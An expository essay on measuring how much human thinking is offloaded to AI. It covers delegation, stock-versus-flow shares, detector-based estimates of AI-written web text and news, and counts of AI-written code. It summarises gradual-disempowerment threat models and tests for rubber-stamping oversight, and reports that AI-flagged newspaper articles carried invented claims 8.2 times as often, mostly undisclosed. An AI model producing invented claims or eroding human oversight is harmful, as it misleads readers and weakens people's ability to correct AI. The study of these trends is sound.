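# Indicators of how much human thinking society has handed to AI

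## What offloading is and what an indicator of it must show

People have long used objects such as shopping lists, calculators and satellite navigation to spare themselves mental work. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading. AI systems that summarise, plan, write and recommend have greatly widened what a person can offload. Some researchers now want to know how much mental work whole societies have passed to AI, and how much of the ability and authority to do that work people have kept. Nobody can observe this directly, and the usual substitute is an indicator, a number collected repeatedly to stand in for the thing of interest, as exam results stand in for learning. Candidates include detectors of AI-written text and surveys, but none is generally accepted. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the American research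 institute RAND, found no widely accepted metric for the erosion of human decision-making.

The standard definition of offloading comes from two psychologists, Evan Risko of the University of Waterloo and Sam Gilbert of University College London. In their review *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), it means any physical action that changes what a task requires a person to process, so that the task takes less mental effort. This is broader than it sounds. Tilting your head to read a slanted line of print counts, since it saves turning the letters round in your mind. (Anyone measuring a society can leave head-tilting aside. The part that matters is the use of something outside the head.)

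Offloading is ordinary and mostly useful. Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*, an account of the review, points out that most people can hold six or seven numbers in mind but not 47. Offloading also has costs. In one experiment, museum visitors remembered the objects they had photographed less well than the ones they had not. People offload when they believe the aid will do better than their own minds, and they are sometimes wrong. So a lot of offloading is not bad in itself, and people's own opinion of how much help they need is weak evidence.

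Notebooks took over some remembering and maps some route-finding, but AI is taking over a wider range of mental tasks. In the TIME article *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?*, Pillay (2026) quotes Risko on the change: "It's starting to creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours." Those things include generating ideas and making decisions.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, use "AI delegation" as a narrower term than offloading. It covers cases where a person adopts an AI's recommendation, interpretation or framing into a consequential decision with little independent checking, little comparison with alternatives or little deliberation. For example, someone who asks a chatbot what a mole on their arm might be is seeking information, but they are delegating if they skip the doctor because of its answer. Delegation is hard to measure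 because an observer has to know what the AI recommended, what the person then did, and what checking came in between. A chat log usually contains only the first of these. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno concede that existing studies do not yet establish widespread delegation in their sense, since most examined intentions, willingness or self-reported use rather than actual reliance.

A person can also delegate some parts of a task and keep others. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026) separates carrying out a step from governing the activity, which means setting the goal and the standards, deciding when to stop and making the final judgment. Someone can govern a task while AI searches, calculates and drafts, or can type every sentence by hand while working on a problem that the AI framed and judging the result by criteria that the AI supplied. A count of prompts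 or minutes could therefore give the same score to a person who accepts the output as it comes, a person who cross-checks it before judging, and a person who writes first and asks the AI to criticize the draft.

### One tax return

Discussions of reliance on AI often conflate three quantities: how much of the work AI does, how much people still decide, and how well people would manage without it (their unaided performance). These can vary separately, as they can when someone uses AI to prepare a tax return.

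Suppose a self-employed translator has done her own tax return with a spreadsheet for ten years. It takes her a weekend. She sorts receipts, adds them up, fills in the form, and settles a few questions with no obvious answer, such as whether a trip to Lisbon was business or holiday.

One spring she gives the receipts to an AI assistant, and AI's share of the work goes from nothing to perhaps nine-tenths. She tells it to leave out anything she can't document, decides about Lisbon herself and reads the finished return. She has as much say over the return as before and, this soon after the change, can still do it by hand as well as she could.

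The next year the assistant does the same nine-tenths of the work. But she is busy, and when it proposes to count Lisbon as business she clicks "accept", as she does with everything else, and signs. AI's share of the work has not changed, but she now decides almost nothing. She could still do the whole return alone if she had to.

Now suppose instead that she had kept on deciding every doubtful question, for eight years, and never touched the sums. The depreciation rules changed twice in that time. She governs the return as firmly as ever and could no longer produce a correct one by herself. (It can go the other way too. Had she asked the assistant to explain each entry, she might know more tax law than when she did it all by hand.)

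It is unclear how long someone can keep governing work that she can no longer do. Zana Buçinca, a researcher on human-AI interaction whom Pillay interviewed, points out that people assume users have the expertise to tell when the AI is wrong, while the AI removes the effort through which expertise forms. So the quantities can move independently in any given year, but a decline in one may still lower another over a decade. This is a reason to measure them separately, since a single number would hide the delay.

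### Validity, denominators, stock and flow

Validity is the degree to which an indicator measures what its users say it measures. An accurate indicator can still have low validity. The translator's figure of nine-tenths could be exactly right and still be a poor measure of who decided about Lisbon.

An indicator is most likely to lose validity when researchers infer what people can do from what they do. In Pillay's article, Gilbert gives the example of maps, which reduced people's incentive to memorise routes but not their capacity to do so. A survey showing that drivers know fewer routes than their parents did would be a valid measure of habit but a bad measure of memory. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) draw on research into cognitive training, where practising a task improves performance on that task but does little for basic abilities. If practising one skill doesn't improve others,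 neglecting it is unlikely to harm them, so a decline in a skill people have handed to AI is weak evidence of a general decline in thinking. An indicator also needs a baseline. A finding that most adults can't file their taxes unaided would prove little about AI, because many of them have always paid an accountant.

A share also depends on its denominator, the total it is measured against. Different denominators can give very different shares, all of them correct. For example, a local newspaper's website might hold 1,000 articles in January, all written by people. Over the year the paper adds 100 articles, 40 of them written by AI. AI's share is 40% of the new articles but only 3.6% of all articles on the site (40 out of 1,100). If the AI articles draw 2,000 of the 50,000 visits to the new articles, AI's share of those visits is 4%.

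Everything on the site at a given date is a stock, and what the paper adds over a period is a flow. AI's share of the stock can rise while its share of the flow falls. Suppose AI writes 30 of the 100 new articles in the second year, down from 40 in the first. Its share of the flow falls from 40% to 30%, but its share of the stock rises from 3.6% (40 of 1,100) to 5.8% (70 of 1,200). Someone watching only the stock would conclude that the paper was relying more on AI, even though it had cut back that year.

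### What the numbers are for

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious case for measuring offloading. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people. Labour receives about 60% of US national income and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so firms need people both as workers and as customers. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI takes over the labour and the thinking, much of the pressure to serve human interests disappears. This can happen through small steps that each seem sensible to whoever takes them. Moon and Boudreaux similarly want long-run monitoring because no single change looks catastrophic, and past some threshold the skills and institutions people would need to take decisions back may no longer exist.

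A task force at Brookings, an American think tank, describes a more immediate worry, a loop in which students offload schoolwork to AI and come to depend on it. Gilbert, a sceptic, remembers the same alarm about Google and television, and thinks that anyone who says this time is different needs a really good argument. Good measurements could support such an argument or show that there isn't one. Some of the measuring can't wait, because Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that AI now shapes what people do before anyone records it as human behaviour, so an AI-free baseline may become impossible to sample.

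For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues would track AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital. They would also track the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and the division of wealth between AI-heavy industries and those that still rely on people.

Their cultural measures include the share of widely consumed content created mainly by humans, the number and depth of relationships between people and AI, and changes in how culture passes from person to person. They add tests of how well AI can sway people emotionally, write persuasive prose or invent an ideology. In politics, they would look at AI's role in legal processes, policy-making and the security services, and at whether traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. They would also look at the complexity of legislation,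 as a rough guide to whether humans can still understand the law.

This is mostly a list of things worth measuring, with little on how to measure them. Someone would have to judge whether AI "primarily" made a corporate decision, and a board that had quickly approved an AI's recommendation would have good reason to deny that it had. Legislative complexity is a doubtful indicator because legislatures wrote hard-to-read tax codes long before chatbots existed. The content measure at least has a sensible denominator, since it covers what people widely consume rather than everything on the web. Nearly all the measures concern how much AI does or decides, and none tests what people can still do unaided. Kulveit and colleagues also leave open, as a research question, how to distinguish AI that augments people from AI that displaces their influence.

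### Krueger's objection

David Krueger, an AI researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues in a short post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, that many proposed measures do not separate uses of AI that strengthen people from uses that weaken them. If everyone used AI to write all of their code, the adoption figure would be 100%, but people might be no less in charge in any sense that matters. Many of them would be pleased that so much valuable work was getting done.

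I think the objection is right about high adoption figures and weaker against low ones.

The share of people in a profession who delegate to AI can't be larger than the share who use it. Low adoption therefore means that few people delegate, but high adoption is compatible with almost any level of delegation, so other evidence is needed.

Krueger suggests several kinds of evidence. Researchers could interview people who use AI in a given way, or ask them whether they feel disempowered. This evidence is the easiest to collect but probably the weakest, because people often misjudge their own abilities. He also mentions formal definitions of empowerment, which score a position roughly by how many different goals someone could reach from it. He notes that this can be misleading, since a remote control for the universe gives you little power if you don't know what the buttons do.

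Krueger's better idea is to test whether people can predict what a system will do, since those who understand it can do so roughly. One could ask the translator, before she opens the assistant's draft, what tax bill she expects. If she comes close, she is still following the work, but if she has no idea, her signature means little. Krueger also proposes sending human overseers cases they ought to flag and counting the ones they miss, which would expose rubber-stamping. A commenter on the post warned that such tests mostly catch the failures their designers expect, and miss institutions that ignore a correct alarm for fear of liability.

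In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to sort the uses by having an AI model rate 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common kind of severe potential, for distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The researchers call it potential because they mostly could not see what users did afterwards. Anthropic, which makes Claude, explains that the raters first set aside purely technical conversations such as coding help, on the grounds that disempowerment hardly arises there. The study therefore relies on an untested assumption about cases like Krueger's coding example.

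Repeated tests with the AI switched off measure how a person's unaided ability changes. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, define a drift rate as a person's unaided score now, minus the earlier unaided score, divided by the time between. Someone who falls from 80 points to 74 in two years drifts by −3 points a year. They read any negative rate as a sign of delegation, but scores can also fall because rules change or people get rusty for other reasons. A comparison group that doesn't use AI would help. They also define a dependency ratio, the AI's score alone divided by the score of person and AI together. Krueger's problem affects this ratio too. On tax returns that the AI gets entirely right, the ratio is 1 whether the person signs blindly or checks every line. So far they have tried these measures only in a computer simulation.

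Ru proposes a way to test whether the extra evidence is worth collecting. Among people with the same amount of AI use, similar tasks and similar ability, researchers would check whether knowing who set the standards and made the final decision improves predictions of outcomes such as later independent performance. If it doesn't, the adoption figure alone is good enough for that purpose.

Even with a perfect record of lost skills, people could still disagree about which losses count. Sharma and colleagues do not consider it disempowering that people who use GPS can no longer navigate by the stars, since nobody needs star navigation to see the world accurately or to act on their own values. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations ask whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to, and keep the expertise to do so. On that view, a skill can be worth preserving and measuring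 even when nobody uses it.

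## Estimating the share of text written by AI

AI use is easier to look for in writing than in other mental work, because people publish what they write. Kulveit and colleagues wanted to track the human-made share of widely consumed content. Several groups have tried to estimate how much of the text on the web, in newspapers and in scientific papers is written by AI. Their estimates for the web range from 10% to about 50%, and much of the gap comes from differences in what they counted.

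### How a detector scores a text

A detector is a program that scores a text, often between 0 and 1, for how closely it resembles AI writing. Most current detectors are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort items. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (Koshiba and Ida-Kimura, 2026) describes a detector for summaries of publicly funded research projects in Japan. Koshiba and Ida-Kimura took 49,683 summaries from the fiscal years 2018 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and labelled them human. One AI model reduced each summary to bullet points, and two others each wrote a new summary from those points, at about the original length. This gave almost 99,000 AI summaries on the same subjects as the human ones, so the classifier couldn't succeed by telling subjects or lengths apart. They then trained a small language model,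 BERT, to label each text as human or AI.

The researchers tested the classifier by repeatedly training it on four-fifths of the projects and scoring the rest. It wrongly flagged 278 of the human summaries and missed 149 of the AI ones. Its sensitivity, the fraction of AI-made texts it flagged, was 99.8%. Its specificity, the fraction of human-made texts it left unflagged, was 99.4%. These figures probably overstate how well it would work on real applications, because the AI summaries in the test came from the same two models and the same instructions as the ones in training. A real applicant may use a newer model and rewrite half of its output.

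Some detectors need no labelled examples. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and AI text tends to consist of words that such a model rates as likely. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) ran two detectors on millions of web pages, and one of them, Binoculars, relies on this tendency. It measures how unpredictable the text is to one language model, then divides by how unpredictable a second model's guesses are to the first. The division adjusts for subjects on which any text would be hard to predict.

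Whatever the method, researchers have to choose the score at which a text counts as AI-written. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) set the cut-off at 0.2 out of 1 so that the free Pangram detector they used would roughly match the company's commercial one. A lower cut-off catches more AI text but also mislabels more human writing as AI.

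### Correcting the count

AI detectors are unreliable for judging a single text. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and a detector score can't settle whether the denial is true. Pangram's own free and commercial detectors disagreed on 4% of the pages that the Pew Research Center ran through both, a substantial share given that only about a tenth of pages were flagged even in the latest sample.

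A large collection is easier. If a detector makes mistakes at a known rate, one can subtract them without knowing which texts it got wrong. The flagged texts are of two kinds, AI texts that the detector caught and human texts that it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Gathering the terms that contain the true share gives

flagged share = true share × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

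and solving for the true share gives the correction:

**true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, which raise the same problem.

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 12% of a collection. The true share is then (0.12 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.88, or about 11.4%. In a collection of 1,000 articles, about 114 would be AI-made. The detector would flag about 102 of those and about 18 of the 886 human-written ones, for a total of 120, or 12%. The flagged share is close to the true share because the 18 false alarms nearly offset the 12 misses.

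Now suppose the same detector flags only 2%. The top of the fraction is 0.02 + 0.98 − 1 = 0, so the estimate is zero. The detector would flag 2% of a collection that contained no AI text at all. (If it flagged 1%, the formula would give a negative share, a sign that the assumed specificity is wrong for that collection.)

The formula also explains why the estimate for a collection can be accurate even when many of the flagged texts were written by people. If 10 texts in 1,000 are AI-made, this detector flags 9 of them and about 20 human ones. Roughly two of every three flagged texts are human-written, but the corrected share is still 1%.

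The estimate depends on both error rates being right. If the detector's sensitivity were 0.60 instead of 0.90, 12% flagged would mean a true share of 17%. Error rates from a laboratory test often don't hold for real texts, as Visokay and colleagues found. They set their main detector, Pangram's free one, to flag 1% of human texts in a test collection, then ran it on web pages from 2019 to 2021, when nearly all text was human. It flagged 4.5% of purely English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on certain sites, which suggests that page templates caused them. As a check, they ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two.

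Sensitivity is harder to measure, since nobody has a list of which live web pages are AI-made. Visokay and colleagues had to estimate it from collections of known AI text, where their main detector caught 72% in one large English set and 36% across other languages. They excluded test texts that resembled the detector's training data. Keeping them would have raised the average sensitivity for English from about 73% to 90% and made the estimated AI share about a fifth too low.

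### Counting words instead of judging texts

In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated the share of AI text in a whole collection, without judging each text separately. Their method, which they first applied to peer reviews at AI conferences, relies on the fact that AI models overuse certain words. They measured how often each word appears in known human text and in known AI text, then found the mixture of the two that best fit the collection.

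Suppose "intricate" appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of AI sentences, and 2% of the sentences in some journal. The journal's rate is a quarter of the way from 1% to 5%, so about a quarter of its sentences came from AI. This is the correction formula again, with the word acting as a detector that has a sensitivity of 0.05 and a specificity of 0.99. Such a detector is too weak to justify accusing anyone, but it is good enough to estimate the AI share of a large collection. The real method pools many words, which makes the estimate steadier.

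Dmitry Kobak and colleagues used a simpler method on abstracts in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. If a word appears in 1 abstract per 1,000 before ChatGPT and in 31 per 1,000 afterwards, and nothing else explains the increase, then AI helped write at least 3% of abstracts. The true share is higher, since many AI-written abstracts don't contain the word. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, 2025) reports the Kobak team's minimum for 2024 as 13.5%. It gives Liang's results for that year as 17.5% of computer science papers and 5% of mathematics papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers.

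Lists of words typical of AI go out of date quickly. Cunningham and colleagues list "delve" and "meticulous" among the most AI-typical words and warn that the list may stop working as models and habits change. Figures from Bestvater and colleagues suggest that this is happening. In pages published since ChatGPT's release, they counted 27 words and phrases that AI models favour. Between early 2024 and early 2026, these stayed at about 26 uses per 10,000 words. The use of em dashes, another habit of AI models, doubled over the same two years, so the two measures point to different trends in AI writing.

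Newer estimates for scientific papers rely more on classifiers. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) applied both a word-based method and Pangram's classifier to titles and abstracts from arXiv. The word-based method wrongly found AI text in 13.1% of computer science review papers from 2020 to 2022, so they corrected for false alarms with the Rogan-Gladen formula, assuming it missed no AI text. The corrected estimates for 2025 were 28.2% of review papers and 18.9% of other papers in computer science. Pangram's classifier, which had flagged none of the older papers, gave 43.3% and 23.3%. In mathematics, it flagged only about 3%.

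(The share and the count can point in different directions here too. In October 2025 arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review papers in computer science, citing AI-written submissions. Review papers did have the higher AI share. But there are so many more of the other papers that those flagged as AI outnumber flagged reviews almost six to one.)

An AI-written abstract doesn't mean the rest of the paper is AI-written. Elazar and Antoniak ran the same detector on the full texts of 430 computer science papers with flagged abstracts, and it flagged 58% of them. Full texts in medicine give lower numbers. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, scored 7,251 articles from one journal, *JAMA Network Open*. The monthly share with signs of AI text in over 10% of the article rose from zero in January 2022 to 11.3% in March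 2025. Only fifteen articles disclosed that AI had helped with the writing, and the detector flagged six. It may miss a good deal of AI text, or the other nine may contain little of it. Koshiba and Ida-Kimura's classifier flagged about 20% of the Japanese project summaries for fiscal 2026.

### Four estimates for the web

Two of the four main estimates measure AI's share of all the text online at a given time, both old and new. Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots by Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that copies much of the public web about once a month. They included all languages, kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, and corrected for false positives and false negatives. They estimate that about 24% of these pages contained text that AI had written or edited by August 2026. Bestvater and colleagues sampled 10,000 English pages per snapshot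 from the same archive and made no correction. They found signs of AI in 10% of pages in July 2026, and in 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release.

The other two studies measure AI's share of newly published text. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled pages from the Internet Archive in the month it first saved them and ran a detector on the longest paragraph of each English page. By mid-2025, the detector classed about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by Graphite, a marketing agency that advises companies on search, covers 55,400 dated English articles from Common Crawl. Averaging three detectors, Graphite found that the AI share reached 36% a year after ChatGPT's launch and has stayed around 50% since early 2025.

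| Source | What it counts | Stock or flow | What counts as AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with enough text | Stock, August 2026 | Any page AI wrote or edited | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | Stock, July 2026 | Score of at least 0.2 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Part of the same stock | Score of at least 0.2 | 35% |
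| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | Flow, mid-2025 | Longest paragraph written or assisted by AI | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | Flow, early 2026 | Most of the text | 50% |

Pew's own two figures show how much the denominator matters. Most of the web is older than ChatGPT. If the detector flags 1% of old pages by mistake and 35% of newer ones, an overall figure of 10% requires only about a quarter of the pages to be new. (This is rough. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and the Pew Research Center warns that these aren't a random subset.)

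The gap between Pew's 10% and Visokay's 24% is harder to explain. Both studies used the same archive, a month apart, and relied mainly on the same Pangram detector. The gap is wider when only English pages are compared, because Visokay and colleagues put purely English pages at 33%. A good part of it comes from their 500-character rule, which removes 42% of captured pages, many of them with hardly any text for AI to have written. They calculate that without this rule their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages. They describe this range as bracketing Pew's 10%, but the whole range is above 10%. The rest of the gap may come from the different cut-offs, or from Pew scoring a page's whole body text and not just its main passage.

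Dolezal's and Graphite's figures differ in the same way. Dolezal's covers new websites, including shops, clubs and company home pages, while Graphite's covers only articles and lists with a label that marks them as articles for search engines. Publishers who add the label probably care about search traffic, and publishing cheap AI articles is an obvious way to try to get it.

The two figures of 35% agree less than they seem to, because Pew's covers everything published between late 2022 and July 2026 that was still online, while Dolezal's covers new sites around mid-2025. Agreement between any of the four estimates is also weaker evidence than it would be if their methods were independent, because all four rely at least partly on Pangram's detectors. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram's free and commercial versions tend to miss the same AI texts, so they left the commercial one out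 of their estimate.

Graphite's plateau is partly compatible with the rising stock, because if half of new articles come from AI year after year, the AI share of all articles keeps climbing towards half. But Visokay and colleagues also found that the climb sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since. A plateau in English articles can't explain that. The AI share would have to be catching up on other kinds of page and in other languages, and they did find a late surge on pages that mix English with another language. None of the estimates comes near the 90% that Europol, the European police agency, forecast in 2022 for 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

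### Where the growth is

Visokay and colleagues also grouped sites into tiers by PageRank, which scores a site higher when many well-linked sites link to it. The top tier holds a few hundred platforms and institutions, such as WordPress.org and the European Union. The bottom two tiers hold 99% of all sites, including those of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and an Elks Lodge in Florida.

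AI text was least common in the top tier (11.6% of pages) and most common in the bottom tier (27.5%). The bottom two tiers account for about 79% of the increase since December 2021, partly because they hold about 70% of the pages. Their AI share also rose more, by 24 percentage points compared with 16 elsewhere, and differences in language, page length and type of domain explain little of this gap. AI text was much rarer on American government and university sites (about 6%) than on .com sites (about 30%).

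### What the share says about offloading

AI's share of text can rise without people writing any less. Suppose a dog-walker who has never had a proper website asks an AI for five pages on leads, fees and holiday cover, and publishes them. AI's share of the web goes up, but she hasn't handed over any writing she used to do. Content farms can use AI to add thousands of articles that no person would have written and few people will ever read. If human writers publish 100 articles a year and AI adds another 100, AI's share is 50%, but the humans are writing as much as before. Detecting offloading would require data on whether the amount of human writing has fallen.

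Detectors can disagree widely about text that people write together with AI. Visokay and colleagues tested theirs on 258 essays and scientific texts written this way, in which the AI typically supplied about three-quarters of the words. Pangram's free detector flagged 94% of them, and Binoculars flagged 34%. Either rate could be reasonable for some measure of AI writing, but the two detectors are clearly measuring different things. Graphite didn't test its detectors on drafts that a person had reworked, although marketing teams often work that way.

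The words on a page also don't show who did the thinking. Koshiba and Ida-Kimura expect that the researchers in their sample mostly asked AI to summarise a plan they had already written, which offloads only a small, dull part of the job. Elazar and Antoniak point out that a detector can't tell such help from AI writing the whole paper or improving the author's English. A detector would flag the summary of a researcher who governed the whole project, in Ru's sense, and used AI only for that summary, but it would miss a chatbot's argument that someone had written up in their own words.

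People may also be picking up AI phrasing from what they read. If human writers start to sound like AI, a detector calibrated on text from before ChatGPT will flag more of them every year. In the worked example, if specificity fell from 0.98 to 0.94, 12% flagged would mean a true share of about 7%, not 11.4%. Nobody can check this on recent pages, because there is no longer a supply of text known to be human. Visokay and colleagues' main model lets the detectors' accuracy change once, after 2021, and gives an interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. In a small trial, they let the false alarm rate drift gradually instead, and the estimate for the latest pages fell to between 9% and 22%. The trial data fitted both versions about equally well. The uncertainty about the 24% is therefore much wider than the published interval, but the finding that obscure sites have more AI text than prominent ones held in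 every full version of the model they tried.

A measure closer to what Kulveit and colleagues had in mind would weight each page by its readers. Nobody has done this for the whole web. Visokay and colleagues suggest PageRank as a substitute, since it gives the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend on each site. They don't publish an overall figure weighted this way, but a rough one can be calculated from their numbers. The top tier has about 4% of the pages and 30% of the PageRank, while the lowest has 38% of the pages and 21% of the PageRank. Weighting the tiers by PageRank lowers the AI share from 24% to between 16% and 21%, depending on the middle tiers. But real people don't click at random, and many arrive from search engines, where the AI share appears to be lower still. The Greek newspaper To Vima reports Graphite's finding that people wrote 86% of the articles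 ranking at the top of Google. That isn't quite comparable with the figure of half for new articles, because a top-ranked article may be years old. Graphite suspects that AI articles get less traffic but hasn't measured it.

Newspapers are a useful case because people read them and editors are supposed to check them. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran Pangram on 186,000 articles that 1,500 papers published online in the summer of 2025. It flagged about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated, with higher shares in small local papers and on topics such as weather. If Pangram's error rates were the same as those Graphite measured on web articles, the true figure would be a little over 7%. In *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as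 news articles to contain AI text, and many of the flagged pieces were published under the names of prominent public figures. In a hand check of 200 flagged articles, about 95% had no disclosure of AI use from either the author or the paper.

Russell and colleagues also found invented claims 8.2 times as often in flagged articles as in the rest. AI may not be the whole cause, since local papers with few staff may make more errors anyway. But an invented claim in print means that nobody caught it, which is some evidence of delegation. The 9% figure alone doesn't provide that evidence.

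## Counting the share of code written by AI

Current estimates of the share of code written by AI run from under 1% to over 90%, a much wider range than for the web, even though code should be easier to count than prose. Programmers keep code in version-control systems, which record the date and author of every change, and much open-source code (code that anyone may read and reuse) is on one website, GitHub.

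Part of the reason is that an estimate may give AI's share of repositories, commits, pull requests, functions or lines. A repository holds one project's files and their history. Programmers change it through commits, each a saved bundle of edits with a short description. On larger projects, they group commits into a pull request, a proposal to merge the edits into the main version, which a colleague can review first. The files contain functions, named blocks of code that each do one job, and each function is made up of lines.

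### A classifier for functions

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) estimates that AI wrote about 29% of functions in the United States in Python, one of the most widely used programming languages. The researchers trained a classifier, much as Koshiba and Ida-Kimura did for Japanese project summaries, on functions that people had certainly written and AI-written versions of the same functions. Many of the human functions came from 2018, before any AI model could code well. Given one human function and one AI function at random, the classifier gives the AI one the higher score about 96% of the time. The team ran it on 5 million functions from 31 million commits and corrected the result for the classifier's errors with the same formula that researchers use for AI text.

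The body of the paper dates the 29% to the end of 2024, when its data stop. The abstract says that AI "currently" writes this share, and a news item from the researchers' institute, Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, dates it both to early 2025 and to the end of 2024. The team's 2025 preprint gave 30.1% for December 2024. Two months after the data end, Anthropic launched Claude Code, a coding agent, which is a tool that edits files and runs programs by itself until it has finished a task. So the 29% describes a period when programmers mostly used AI to complete lines or to answer questions in a chat window.

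The preprint's share covers only functions in which a commit changed more than 80% of the lines. A one-line fix to a fifty-line function is left out, even if finding the error took the programmer a morning. The published data contain only about one function for every six commits, so most commits contributed nothing. If AI is better at writing new functions than at repairing old ones, 29% overstates its share of programming as a whole.

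Within those limits, the classifier is the only one of these instruments that can compare people who don't disclose their AI use. It estimated the AI-written share of code at 23% to 24% in Germany and France, 20% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China. Newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code and the most experienced developers for 27%. At the average American level of AI use, experienced developers' commits rose by an estimated 6.2%, while early-career developers showed no significant gain. This pattern is slightly worrying because the developers who handed the largest share of their coding to AI had had the least time to learn the work.

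### Traces that coding tools leave

Coding agents often leave evidence of their use in the repository. Many read standing instructions from a file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that developers usually store with the code. Many also add a line to each commit naming the agent as co-author. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched 128,018 GitHub projects for such traces and estimated that 22% to 29% of them had adopted coding agents by 21 February 2026. Their update for the end of May gives 32% to 38%. The same team had estimated 15% to 19% for mid-October 2025 in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026).

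The lower end of each range counts only projects with a visible trace of an agent, and the upper end allows for hidden use. In a rerun in April 2026, about 18,800 projects had agent files or a setting to ignore such files. Presumably nearly all of them had used an agent, but only 65% had a commit visibly made by one. The upper end assumes that the same percentage applies to projects that used agents but had no agent files. Since 15,015 projects without agent files had marked commits, about 23,200 would have used agents (15,015 divided by 0.65), which raises the total from 26% to 33%.

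These are shares of projects, and one signed commit is enough for a project to count. They also depend heavily on the choice of projects. *Agentic Very Much!* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to 12,794 projects started after late August 2025. Between 72% and 76% of these showed traces of agents, compared with 26% to 33% of older projects at the same time. Among projects using agents, the median share of AI-assisted commits was close to 30% in the new group and 10% in the old one. The new projects are not a fair sample of programming, though. The study included only projects with at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines, and new projects had only about seven months to reach those thresholds, which is easier with an agent. Many of the new projects are also themselves tools for AI agents.

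Counting commits instead of projects gives much lower figures. *Who's Writing Open Source Code?*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, covers about 24,000 commits to 15 important open-source projects in the first half of 2026. RedMonk counted a commit if its author was an autonomous agent or if an AI tool was listed as co-author. Dozens of commits matched, well under 1% of the total. RedMonk presents this as a minimum, because programmers can submit AI-written code under their own names.

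A wider count covers the 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the most heavily used software packages, the ready-made components that other programs rely on. In the same six months, 4.13% of commits to these repositories carried a marker of AI help. The monthly rate rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Running the same scanner on RedMonk's 15 projects with RedMonk's two signals gives 0.54%. Adding two further signals raises that to only 1.05%, so most of the gap comes from the choice of projects. RedMonk's selection was biased towards the older language C, and two of the 15 projects supplied 73% of its matches. Even in the wider set, ten repositories supply about 41% of the marked commits, and most of the active repositories have none.

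All these counts depend on voluntary disclosure. Before agents, a programmer had to type a comment to disclose AI help. *On Developers' Self-Declaration of AI-Generated Code* (2025) examines 613 snippets that developers had labelled in this way. The most popular agents sign their work automatically, and by October 2025 they had signed millions of commits and pull requests. But users can turn the signature off, and ordinary autocomplete never leaves one.

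A change in a tool's settings can therefore look like a change in behaviour. *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), by Amplifying, a research group that tracks these signatures, reports that the code editor Cursor signed almost no commits before February 2026 and then about a million a month through the spring. Its users were surely using AI before then. Amplifying's weekly count of pull requests from Jules, a Google agent, fell from 13,700 in December 2025 to nine in late November 2026, while Amplifying was still calling Jules a fast grower. It is more likely that the signal broke than that nearly everyone stopped using Jules. The same caution applies to Amplifying's figure for the share of pull requests that carry an agent's mark, which is the most recent of its kind. It found a mark on 17.8% of 1,990 public pull requests sampled from the newest on GitHub. Its figure for October, across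 32 programming languages, is 30.1%.

### Developers' estimates and company records

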